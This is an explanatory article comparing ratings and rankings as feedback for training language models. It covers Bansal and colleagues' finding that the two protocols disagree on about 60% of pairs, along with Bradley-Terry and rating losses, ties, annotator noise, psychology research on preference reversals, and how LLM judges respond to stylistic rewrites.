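# Ratings and rankings disagree: what this means for collecting feedback to train language models

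## What are ratings and rankings, and how does each train a model?

Ratings and rankings are the two standard forms of feedback on a language model's answers. A rating is a score for one answer, for example 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A ranking is a choice between two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with "equal" as a third option. Developers collect these judgements from paid people or other AI models because most people can recognise a helpful answer, but nobody can write down a formula for one. Training on the judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from AI feedback when a model does the judging.

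In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and rankings of the same answers and found that the two disagreed on about 60% of pairs, even though scoring two answers seems to imply which one is better. Their experiment is small enough to follow each step from collecting a judgement to training a model on it.

### From judgements to a trained model

Bansal and colleagues took 5,200 instructions of the sort that users give an assistant and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write five answers to each. An annotator is the person or machine that judges the answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, provided most of the judgments, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk provided a smaller set. The feedback protocol determines what the annotator sees and what form the judgment takes. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7 under the rating protocol,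 and picked one of two answers under the ranking protocol. Language models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and recorded "equal" when the choice changed with the order.

These judgements cover only existing answers. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. They fit it so that its numbers reproduce the annotators' judgements.

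Reinforcement learning uses those scores to adjust the language model's weights, making high-scoring answers more likely. Bansal and colleagues used a simpler method, best-of-n, which leaves the weights unchanged. They sampled n answers to each new prompt (n = 64), scored them all with the reward model, and kept the one with the highest score. Only which answer scores highest matters, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 3.

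### Alone or side by side, order or amount

The words "rating" and "ranking" combine two separate distinctions. The first is whether the annotator sees one answer or two at once. The second is whether the annotator gives only an order ("B is better than A") or an amount ("A is a 6", "B is much better than A"). Feedback that gives only an order is called ordinal, and feedback that also gives the size of the difference is called cardinal. Papers often call ratings "absolute" or "pointwise" feedback and rankings "relative" or "pairwise" feedback, but those names don't show whether the feedback is ordinal or cardinal.

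| | Verdict gives an order | Verdict gives an amount |
|---|---|---|
| Answer seen alone | None: a single answer has nothing to be ordered against | Rating |
| Answers seen side by side | Ranking | Preference strength; side-by-side scores |

To record preference strength, annotators choose the better answer and mark how much better it is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators three strengths in each direction: "slightly better", "better" and "much better". They left out an "equal" option so that annotators wouldn't avoid choosing, but let them mark both answers as too bad to compare. With side-by-side scores, the annotator sees both answers and gives each its own number, as in a follow-up test by Bansal and colleagues. These scores show both the level of each answer and the gap between them. Preference strength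 shows only the gap, since "much better" could describe a 7 against a 3 or a 5 against a 1.

An experiment that sets plain ratings against plain rankings therefore changes two things at once, and a disagreement could come from either.

A rating of 6 is higher than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not mean as much to an annotator as the step from 2 to 3. Bansal and colleagues call the rating an ordinal value, but a training objective can treat it as an amount.

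### The two training objectives

For ratings, the researchers first rescale the 1-to-7 score to a number a′ between 0 and 1. The natural way is a′ = (a − 1)/6, which turns a 6 into 0.83. The reward model gives a raw number f(x, y) for prompt x and answer y, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) presses that number into the same range. Training then minimises the average squared error:

rating loss = (σ(f(x, y)) − a′)²

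If the reward model predicts 0.60 for an answer rated 6, the loss is about 0.054. Each answer contributes to the loss separately, and the level of its rating matters.

For rankings, the usual objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives every answer a hidden strength g and assumes that A beats B with probability σ(g(A) − g(B)). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the annotator made:

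ranking loss = −log σ(g(preferred) − g(rejected))

When the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged, so a single answer's score has no fixed meaning. A reward model of this kind can pick the best of 64 answers without indicating whether that answer is good.

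The formula needs one preferred and one rejected answer, and a tie supplies neither, so Bansal and colleagues removed every "equal" pair before training. One could instead enter a tied pair in both orders at half weight, and the loss would then pull the two scores together. The standard objective doesn't do this, and dropping ties can discard a lot of data. When GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked the pairs in the comparison, it judged 47% of them "equal". Ratings avoid this loss because two answers that each score 6 are still two training examples. Ties may also remain when annotators are forbidden to give them. When Wang and colleagues averaged the preferences of several annotators, 22% of their samples averaged to zero, and they excluded those from training too.

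Wang and colleagues tested two ways to include preference strength in the ranking loss. Let m be 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and let d be the preferred answer's lead. The first loss, −log σ(d − m), requires a bigger lead where the annotator saw a bigger difference. The second, −m log σ(d), gives a "much better" pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. Many developers use neither. For example, in its early RLHF work, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a plain choice for the reward model, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

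### Turning ratings into an order

Comparing ratings with rankings requires converting them to the same form. Ratings are easy to convert into rankings, since the answer with the higher score wins and equal scores make a tie. Rankings can't be converted into ratings, because the order of the answers doesn't show how large their scores would be.

Suppose an annotator rates three answers separately and gives A a 6, B a 6 and C a 4. These ratings imply that A and B are equally good and that both are better than C. A second annotator then sees A and B side by side and prefers B. Bansal and colleagues give a pair 1 point if the label implied by the ratings exactly matches the ranking label and 0 otherwise, so this pair gets 0 and counts as a disagreement.

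But the two annotators may hold the same opinion. B could be better by less than one point on the scale, and both answers would then round to 6. Such cases are common. Annotators for Wang and colleagues scored two answers from 1 to 5 and then compared them. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, they still consistently preferred one answer.

If the second annotator had preferred C to A, the verdicts would be opposite. This is a reversal, the strict form of feedback inconsistency. The 60% figure includes both reversals and cases where only one verdict is a tie.

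### Win rate and Cohen's kappa

Two measures recur throughout this literature. Win rate compares a model with a fixed reference model over a set of prompts:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

Bansal and colleagues used 553 new prompts and took DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the reference. A tie counts as half a win, so a model with 200 wins, 153 ties and 200 losses would score exactly 50%. Either protocol can be used to decide who wins. Under rankings, the annotator compares the two answers directly. Under ratings, the annotator scores each answer alone and the higher score wins. The formula ignores the size of the win, so 7 against 2 counts the same as 5 against 4. A protocol that produces many ties moves win rates towards 50%.

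Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share that chance would produce, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement, p_e, is the sum over all labels of the product of the two annotators' shares for that label. If both annotators label pairs "equal" 40% of the time and choose each of the two answers 30% of the time, p_e is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34. If they agree on 60% of pairs, kappa is 0.26/0.66, or about 0.39.

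For graded verdicts, weighted kappa penalises a large disagreement more than a small one. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for their raw preference strengths. It rose to 0.878 after they kept the three most similar annotations per task, dropped tasks where even those were far apart, and removed the near-ties. Because the higher figure describes the cleaned dataset, the raw figure is the better guide to how often people agree when they compare two answers and say which is better and by how much.

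### The usual case for each protocol

One argument for rankings is that people use rating scales differently, so one annotator's 5 may be another's 7. The human annotators in *Peering Through Preferences* gave a large share of answers the top score of 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave that score to fewer than 5%. A harsh grader and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better. Answers to some prompts are also hard to score on any scale. It is easier to say which of two poems about roses in the style of Shakespeare one likes more than to decide whether one of them is a 4 or a 5.

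Ratings have arithmetic on their side. Scoring k answers to a prompt takes k ratings, but comparing all of them takes k(k − 1)/2 rankings, which is 10 for five answers and 2,016 for sixty-four. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 rankings, or roughly 0.6 cents against 1.3 cents apiece. That difference in unit price comes almost entirely from asking about each pair in both orders. A single query cost about the same under either protocol, so the saving lies in needing fewer of them. (Nobody is obliged to compare every pair, of course, and developers have found ways around it.)

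Ratings also show how good an answer is, whereas a ranking of two bad answers still puts one first. One annotator's rankings can be inconsistent in a way that ratings cannot: A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama 3 models as LLM judges, which are language models acting as annotators, and found such cases in 10.8% of samples with the smaller model and 7.6% with the larger.

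### Protocols in use in 2025 and 2026

Rankings are still the default. Lambert writes that common practice is to train on them and keep any ratings as extra information. A ranking usually takes the form of a graded choice between two answers, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Chat products also collect thumbs up and thumbs down, which are ratings on a two-point scale. Some datasets, such as UltraFeedback and its descendants, convert ratings into rankings by pairing the highest-scoring answer with a random lower-scoring one.

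Some training runs now combine ratings and rankings. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two answers before scoring them. It scores the answers side by side, giving each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and expresses preference strength with a ranking score from 1 (the first answer is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). Its training data include human comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset and from Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two models.

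NVIDIA's later models keep the side-by-side format but differ in which answers they compare. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model compares every pair of sampled answers to a prompt. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds written principles, such as a user's own criteria. The reward model can judge each pair on these principles separately before judging it overall, but only the overall scores are used in training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares each answer with a fixed answer from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, rather than with the model's other answers, and averages the scores on the separate rubrics. Sixteen answers then need 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Using the same reference answer also gives the scores for one prompt a common zero point, which ordinary rankings lack.

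Some reward models still judge only which answer is better, not by how much. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on the online retailer Shopee's model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, describes a reward model that outputs "A", "B" or "TIE". The developers added the tie because two answers of about equal quality could not be marked as such in a two-way choice. Where a reference answer exists, the model in training gets a reward of 1 if its answer is judged better than the reference or tied with it, and 0 if it is judged worse. The Bradley-Terry objective, by contrast, discards ties.

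DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has moved further from the 2023 pipeline. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number. Instead, the language model evaluates its own outputs using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. This is closer to rating than to ranking, and it needs only a minimal set of human annotations. It is harder to say how much human judgement goes into other developers' newest models because, according to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data is unknown.

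## How often do ratings and rankings disagree, and what does the 60% figure measure?

Ratings and rankings gave different verdicts on 59.4% of pairs when people judged the answers, and on 58% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. In only a minority of these disagreements did the two protocols pick opposite winners. In the rest, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner. Bansal and colleagues never ran the same protocol twice, so the 60% figure mixes the effect of changing protocols with the ordinary inconsistency of annotators, which is large in other datasets.

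### The data behind the figure

The researchers drew 500 pairs at random from those that GPT-3.5-Turbo had ranked. Four Mechanical Turk workers ranked each pair, and four others rated each of the 1,000 answers, giving 2,000 rankings and 4,000 ratings. The comparison combines the responses of three of the four workers per item into one verdict. The researchers presumably combined them as they did in a related test of rater agreement, where they took the majority ranking (picking a label at random if all three workers differed) and rounded the average rating to a whole number. Rounding can hide a difference between two averages or enlarge it. For example, 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5, but 5.33 and 5.67 become 5 and 6.

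Each cell below gives a share of all pairs. The rows show the order implied by the ratings, and the columns show the ranking.

People, 500 pairs:

| | Ranked answer 1 better | Ranked answer 2 better | Ranked equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated answer 1 higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 29.1% |
| Rated answer 2 higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| Rated equal | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 40.8% |
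| Total | 32.0% | 37.1% | 30.9% | |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs:

| | Ranked answer 1 better | Ranked answer 2 better | Ranked equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated answer 1 higher | 7.4% | 4.5% | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| Rated answer 2 higher | 4.4% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Rated equal | 14.7% | 15.0% | 27.7% | 57.4% |
| Total | 26.5% | 26.4% | 47.1% | |

The protocols agree on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which adds up to 40.6% for people and 42.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction has the two disagreement figures the wrong way round.)

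### Ties, reversals and chance

The breakdown below is a calculation from these two tables, not a result that Bansal and colleagues report.

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie under one protocol only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Reversal | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Reversals among pairs with a winner under both protocols | 34% | 38% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33% | 38% |
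| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.06 |

So ratings and rankings produce opposite winners for about one pair in seven when people give the feedback, and one in eleven when GPT-3.5-Turbo does. These rates are much less alarming than 60%, but they are low largely because there are many ties, and a pair can only reverse if both protocols produce a winner. Among pairs where both did, the winners differed about a third of the time or slightly more, compared with half the time if they were chosen by coin flip.

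Agreement looks even weaker after correcting for chance, as kappa does. From the totals in the human table, chance agreement is 0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371, or about 0.33. Actual agreement is only slightly higher, at 0.406, so kappa is 0.11. With only 500 pairs, the margin of error for kappa is roughly 0.06 either way, so the true value is probably above zero but small.

Ties account for most of the weak agreement between ratings and rankings. If ties under the two protocols were unrelated, both would produce a tie on 12.6% of the pairs judged by people, and the actual share is 13.3%. People ranked the responses "equal" in 33% of the pairs with tied ratings and 30% of the pairs without. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the shares are 48% and 46%. A tie under one protocol therefore barely predicts a tie under the other. Leaving out every pair with a tie raises kappa to 0.32 for people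 and 0.23 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the choice of winner is somewhat consistent across the two protocols.

### What else differed between the protocols

This is less surprising given how the ties arose. Workers who ranked pairs saw a button labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". There was no such warning for workers who rated answers, and a tie appeared whenever two of their scores matched, which is likely when about 80% of answers score above 4 on a 7-point scale.

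GPT-3.5-Turbo had no "equal" option when ranking. A ranking tie means that its choice changed when the answers were shown in the other order, so these ties measure its sensitivity to position at least as much as any similarity between the answers. Its rating ties came about because it gave most answers a 5 or a 6.

The two prompts also differed in their instructions and worked examples. The rating prompt instructed GPT-3.5-Turbo to think step by step before giving a score, while the ranking prompt instructed it to print its choice "with no other text". Models of that generation did their reasoning in the text they wrote, so GPT-3.5-Turbo had little room to reason when ranking. The worked examples for ranking named a winner, but those for rating only placed the answer in a "lower rung" or "higher rung" and never gave a number.

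Thirteen workers gave all the ratings and 13 others gave all the rankings, so the human table compares two groups of people as well as two protocols. The two groups would disagree to some extent even if both had given rankings.

To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed second rounds of ratings and rankings, each from new workers. Most of the 60% would come from the change of protocol if two rounds of rankings disagreed on 20% of pairs, but very little would if they disagreed on 55%.

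The paper's robustness checks don't fill this gap. Changing which three of the four workers were counted moved the result by a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, but any two such trios share two workers. Varying GPT-3.5-Turbo's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, gave a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Ratings and rankings disagreed on 54% of pairs for a later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and on 50% for GPT-4, with a margin of error of 4 points. GPT-4's lower figure suggests that weak judging accounts for part of the original result. Otherwise, these checks show that the disagreement rate is stable, but a rate produced by noise can also be stable, just as two fair coins disagree on about half of all tosses each time the experiment is repeated.

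A more informative check compared the order implied by scores given side by side with the order implied by scores given separately. The two orders disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. Since both came from scores, the difference between scoring and choosing cannot fully explain why ratings and rankings disagree. Bansal and colleagues conclude that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. That may be right, but noisy scores would produce the same number.

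### How much annotators disagree under one protocol

The study contains one measure of rater agreement. A fourth worker's ranking agreed with the combined ranking of the other three 62.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreed with it 60.5% of the time. The 40.6% agreement between ratings and rankings looks low next to these figures.

The researchers scored the two comparisons differently. When only one side said "equal", they gave half a point for agreement between raters but nothing for agreement between protocols. With half points, the human protocols agree at a rate of 63.1% (40.6 plus half of 45.0), practically the same as the 62.7% agreement between workers using one protocol. The apparent drop from 63% to 41% therefore comes entirely from the scoring rule. The choice of protocol could still have a real effect, because the protocol comparison sets trios of workers against each other,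 and a trio is less noisy than a single worker. The lower noise could offset disagreement caused by the protocols. The 62.7% figure is also not high, since labels drawn at random in the proportions of the human table would score 56%.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which had people compare research ideas generated by AI systems, offers a closer parallel. Two human annotators using the same protocol gave exactly the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts on 10%. On the remaining 46% or so, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. In the 2023 human table, 14.2% of verdicts were opposite and 45% had a tie on one side only. The sample was small (the 95% interval for exact agreement runs from 30% to 58%), but the pattern that looked like a conflict between ratings and rankings can evidently arise without any ratings.

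Noise might explain some of the 60%. Huang, Zong and colleagues estimated how reliable annotators were in two preference datasets in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). Their statistical model assumes that each pair of answers has a hidden true label (one answer is better, the other is better, or they tie) and estimates how often each annotator gives that label. Average reliability was 0.646 in MultiPref, which had 227 annotators, and 0.617 in HelpSteer2, the dataset that Wang and colleagues extended with preferences. The HelpSteer2 estimate is rougher because that dataset doesn't identify its annotators.

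Suppose two annotators each give the true label 64.6% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the other two labels. They would give the same label on only 48% of pairs (0.646² + 2 × 0.177²), and majority votes from two panels of three such annotators would match on about 60%. Noise alone would therefore make two panels using the same protocol disagree on about 40% of pairs, which is two-thirds of the 60% disagreement in the 2023 human data. This estimate is rough because it uses a reliability figure from other annotators and assumes independent errors, and the Mechanical Turk workers could have been more or less reliable. But 40% is a more sensible baseline than zero, which is the baseline implied by attributing the whole 60% to the difference in protocol.

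The same model also increased the number of ties. When Huang and colleagues gave the annotators' votes equal weight, 12% of pairs in each dataset were ties. When they accounted for the annotators' reliability, the shares were 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Many pairs with a nominal winner may therefore have no clear winner.

People disagree with their own earlier judgments as well as with each other. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. Of the 75 pairs on which they had first preferred one answer, they preferred the same answer again on 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better. The other 32% include changes to "about the same", so they are not all reversals. Participants using the same protocol both times still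 dropped an earlier preference about as often as the 2023 protocols produced opposite winners.

Ratings are also inconsistent. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two answers were, then scored some pairs again later with the order reversed. They gave the same score both times in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. Agreement between people was lower in *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual grammar and translation. Any two of its three human raters gave the same score on 46% to 53% of items. They came within one point on 78% to 82%, but a one-point difference is enough to turn a tie into a win.

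The amount of noise varies between studies. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 answers had an average correlation of 0.967. Comparisons can be dependable too. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators gave identical labels to 70 of 100 comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.71. That task had well-defined criteria, unlike the open-ended instructions in the 2023 study.

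Some of the disagreement may also not be noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes disagree because they hold different values, and that some of their answers don't reflect a settled preference. Where there is no settled preference, there is no true label for ratings or rankings to recover, even with more annotators per pair.

### When the same people use both protocols

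Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of separate groups by having the same annotators score the two answers and then compare them. The gap between the helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the preference (0.90). The gap was three or four points for 93.4% of the strong preferences and one point for 58% of the slight ones. However, annotators sometimes preferred one of two equally scored answers, and 7.4% of samples had different scores but no overall preference.

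A correlation of 0.90 is much higher than a kappa of 0.11, but the design favoured consistency. Annotators saw both answers while scoring them and chose between them straight afterwards, so few would contradict a score they had just given. Filtering also removed much of the disagreement among annotators from the published preferences, raising weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. For example, if four annotators gave a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the sign shows which answer they preferred, Wang and colleagues would have kept the three closest verdicts (−1, 2 and 3), then discarded the pair because these were still too far apart. Steps like this brought kappa to 0.843 even before near-ties were removed. The 0.90 therefore shows how well scores and preferences can match under favourable conditions, not how well separate ratings predict rankings.

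Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two translations without marking errors. The researchers calculated scores from the number and severity of the errors, so marking errors was a more structured task than giving a rating from 1 to 7.

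Error scores for single translations agreed with the side-by-side choices on 55% of pairs, averaged over two language pairs. Ties explain less of the disagreement here. Single-translation scores tied on about 7% of pairs and side-by-side choices on 16% to 19%, so at least 17% of the Chinese-to-English pairs and 23% of the English-to-German pairs were reversals. Keeping the same annotators doesn't make the protocols agree. However, Song and colleagues picked translation systems of similar quality, which made the comparisons hard, and collected the single-translation judgements a year before the side-by-side ones.

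The middle setting, where annotators marked errors side by side, is useful because it differs from each of the other two in only one way. It agreed on 63.5% of pairs with marking errors separately, which changes what annotators saw, and on 62.8% with simple choices, which change the form of their verdict. Changing both lowered agreement to 55%. If noise explained everything, the three figures should be closer together. Different tie rates may account for some of the gap, but this is better evidence of a real, though modest, protocol effect than anything in the 2023 tables.

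Song and colleagues also measured how well the translators agreed with each other in each setting, using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For English to German, alpha was 0.23 for separate error marking, 0.36 for side-by-side error marking and 0.24 for simple choices. For Chinese to English, all three values were between 0.22 and 0.25. Seeing both translations increased agreement most when translators still had to mark errors.

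Experts agreed with each other more when comparing Chinese paintings than when rating them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated 150 paintings and, after two days' rest, compared them in pairs. The researchers then converted each expert's ratings into orders for the same pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings, and all five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing directly and 28.7% when their ratings were converted. Individual experts made the same choice 78% to 93% of the time when shown a pair again. They were more consistent than the chatbot users were after three days, but they were specialists and saw the repeated pairs within the same annotation phase. The researchers describe the 2023 study as having used the same annotators for both protocols, which is wrong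 for its human data.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger advantage for comparisons. Eight people judged how well captions fitted images, and average kappa was 0.69 for ratings converted into orders, 0.85 for comparisons across different images and 0.78 for comparisons of two captions for one image. But each task had only ten items, and the pairs differed between tasks. In the comparisons across different images, the two captions differed by an average of 2.57 points on a 5-point scale, so almost any method would have identified the better one.

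## Why do ratings and rankings differ, and when is each more accurate?

Ratings and rankings conflict more often when two answers are close in quality. Rating scales are often too coarse to separate such answers, and annotators seem to weigh different qualities when they compare two answers than when they rate one alone. Which protocol is more accurate depends on the pair. LLM judges usually detect smaller differences when they rank, but an assertive or wordy style misleads them more often than when they rate.

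### Close pairs

Bansal and colleagues measured the gap between the two ratings in each pair. For human annotators, the gap averaged 1.58 points when ratings and rankings picked the same winner, 1.28 when they picked opposite winners (reversals), and 1.29 when the ranking was "equal". For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the averages were 1.22, 1.12 and 1.12, in the same order. Two unequal whole-number scores must differ by at least one point. Above that minimum, the human gap was about twice as large when the protocols agreed (0.58) as it was for reversals (0.28).

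The workers who ranked the answers were also more divided on inconsistent pairs. The researchers counted each of the four votes on a pair as +1 for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for "equal", then added them up. They call the result a "variation score", although a higher number means more agreement. The average was 0.50 for consistent pairs and 0.36 for inconsistent ones. They presumably ignored the sign of each total, since pairs favoring the first answer would otherwise cancel out pairs favoring the second.

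Errors are more likely under both protocols when two answers are close in quality. Suppose ratings and rankings each identify the better answer 95% of the time and their errors are independent. They will then pick opposite winners on 9.5% of pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If each is right only 60% of the time, they will disagree on 48% of pairs. Close pairs can therefore produce many reversals even if annotators value the same things under both protocols. But independent errors would not cause the two protocols to favour different kinds of answers.

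### Coarse scales

Ratings can also tie when the answers are not equally good. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), four LLM judges scored answers from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, 10,800 pairs in all. The scores conflicted with the comparisons on 23% of pairs for the best judge, Llama-3.1-70B, and on 37% for the worst, Llama-3.2-3B. As in the 2023 study, a tie in only one of the two methods also counted as a conflict. The rates may be lower partly because the researchers balanced the dataset across score levels and so included many pairs with a clear difference.

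They reduced the conflicts by using more of the judge's output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and ordinary scoring keeps only one of them. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. It gives answer B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. If the judge outputs the likeliest score, both answers get a 4. Weighting each score by its probability separates them:

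A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

B: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6

The full method first asks for a score on a 100-point scale. It then takes the probabilities of the permitted scores, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the weighted average as above. Finally, it shrinks the result to the size of the original five-point scale, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. (The printed formula takes exponentials of the probabilities themselves, though the text describes applying them to logits, the model's raw outputs. Followed literally, it would squeeze the scores towards the middle of the scale.)

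With this method, conflicts fell to between 15% and 29%. For Llama-3.1-70B, probability weighting alone reduced them from 23.3% to 17.1%, the 100-point scale alone to 17.9%, and the two together to 14.9%. For GPT-4o, the full method reduced conflicts less, from 28.0% to 22.6%.

Some of this improvement arises only because scores with decimals seldom tie. Even breaking ties at random would remove about half of the conflicts in which the scores tied and the comparison had a winner. Closeness to the human-checked reference scores is a more informative measure. On the 100-point scale, the new scores were closer than the ordinary scores in 52% to 56% of cases, a modest gain. The quality of the judge matters too. With the ordinary five-point scale, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for reasoning had conflicts on 59% of pairs, about twice the standard model's 30%.

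A judge given a 100-point scale may use only some of the points. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 different values. On the same 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5's separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, but it called only 3.9% of the pairs ties when it compared the answers directly and was allowed to declare a tie.

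GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores differed. When it compared the answers in these pairs directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of them, and its choices matched the reference 78.5% of the time. This agreement was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore often pick the better answer by comparing the two, even though it had rated them equally. The reference scores were supplied with the dataset, so these figures measure agreement with those scores rather than with an established truth.

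Finer ratings recover some of the lost information. In a smaller test on 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five GPT-5 scores for each answer. The share of prompts with a tie for first place among four answers fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so in many cases where averaging broke a tie, the top-scoring answer evidently wasn't the best one.

### Seeing two answers together

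Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their verdicts on answers to 50 instructions, with separate groups for ratings and rankings. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question based on the word "peeling". The question had to contain 15 to 30 words, name PersonX and PersonY only once each, and have PersonX as its answer. Neither answer included a blank. The first was a question about which of two people was better at peeling oranges. The second was a short story about an orange, a knife and a sip of juice, followed by a question about who was peeling and the answer to it.

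Two of the three rankers preferred the story. One wrote that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found the plainer answer boring in comparison. The raters gave the story 2, 1 and 2, and the plainer answer 4, 4 and 5. They said the story broke the rules by being too long, repeating the names, and allowing either person to be the answer.

The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring denser answers and rankers favouring accuracy. The wider data support neither version as a general rule. In the rankings, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise with length either.

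In another example, the rankers were stricter than the raters. The instruction asked for a question about how often an event happens, without revealing the answer in the text. Raters gave both responses high scores and explained what each did well. Two of the three rankers chose the first response, and one of them objected that the second mentioned the answer. The explanations suggest that comparison draws attention to differences, but not that it always makes people care more about style or less about rules. With so few examples and different people in each group, some of the contrast may reflect individual differences.

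Psychologists studied this kind of reversal long before language models existed. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, distinguished joint evaluation, in which people see two options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they judge each option alone. The hypothesis is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison, so separate evaluation gives more weight to attributes that are easy to judge alone. In four experiments with college students, Hsee used pairs of options in which one was better on a hard-to-judge attribute and the other on an easy one, and found that preferences could change depending on whether the options were evaluated jointly or separately. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with such reversals and explained them in the same way.

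In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who each saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a larger set with 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, and a few broken ones. Broken plates are obviously a defect, but it is hard to say on its own whether 31 pieces is a lot. When people saw both sets together, they preferred the larger one.

The "peeling" example fits this explanation. A rater can check the word count without seeing another answer, but dullness is easier to notice next to a livelier answer. Under this hypothesis, which protocol is more accurate depends on which attribute matters more. Comparison helps when the important attribute is hard to judge, as with the dinnerware, but it may distract raters from easy-to-check rules when the instruction makes those more important.

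The way people are asked to respond can also change which option they prefer. Hsee distinguishes his reversals from those that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic reported in 1988 between choice and matching, a task in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. People see both options in both tasks, so a reversal between them has to come from how people respond.

*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* describes an experiment in which people evaluated gambles either one at a time or together, and either chose a gamble or set a minimum selling price for it. Whether choosing or pricing, they preferred high-variance gambles when evaluating them separately and low-variance gambles when evaluating them together. In this experiment, whether people saw the gambles separately or together mattered more than how they responded. For language, the translation study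 by Song and colleagues suggests that both matter.

### When style misleads the judge

When ratings and rankings disagree, one way to find out which is wrong is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and recorded which answer each of four LLM judges preferred. They then told OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. The judges' rankings flipped to favor the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases, and their ratings did so in 9%.

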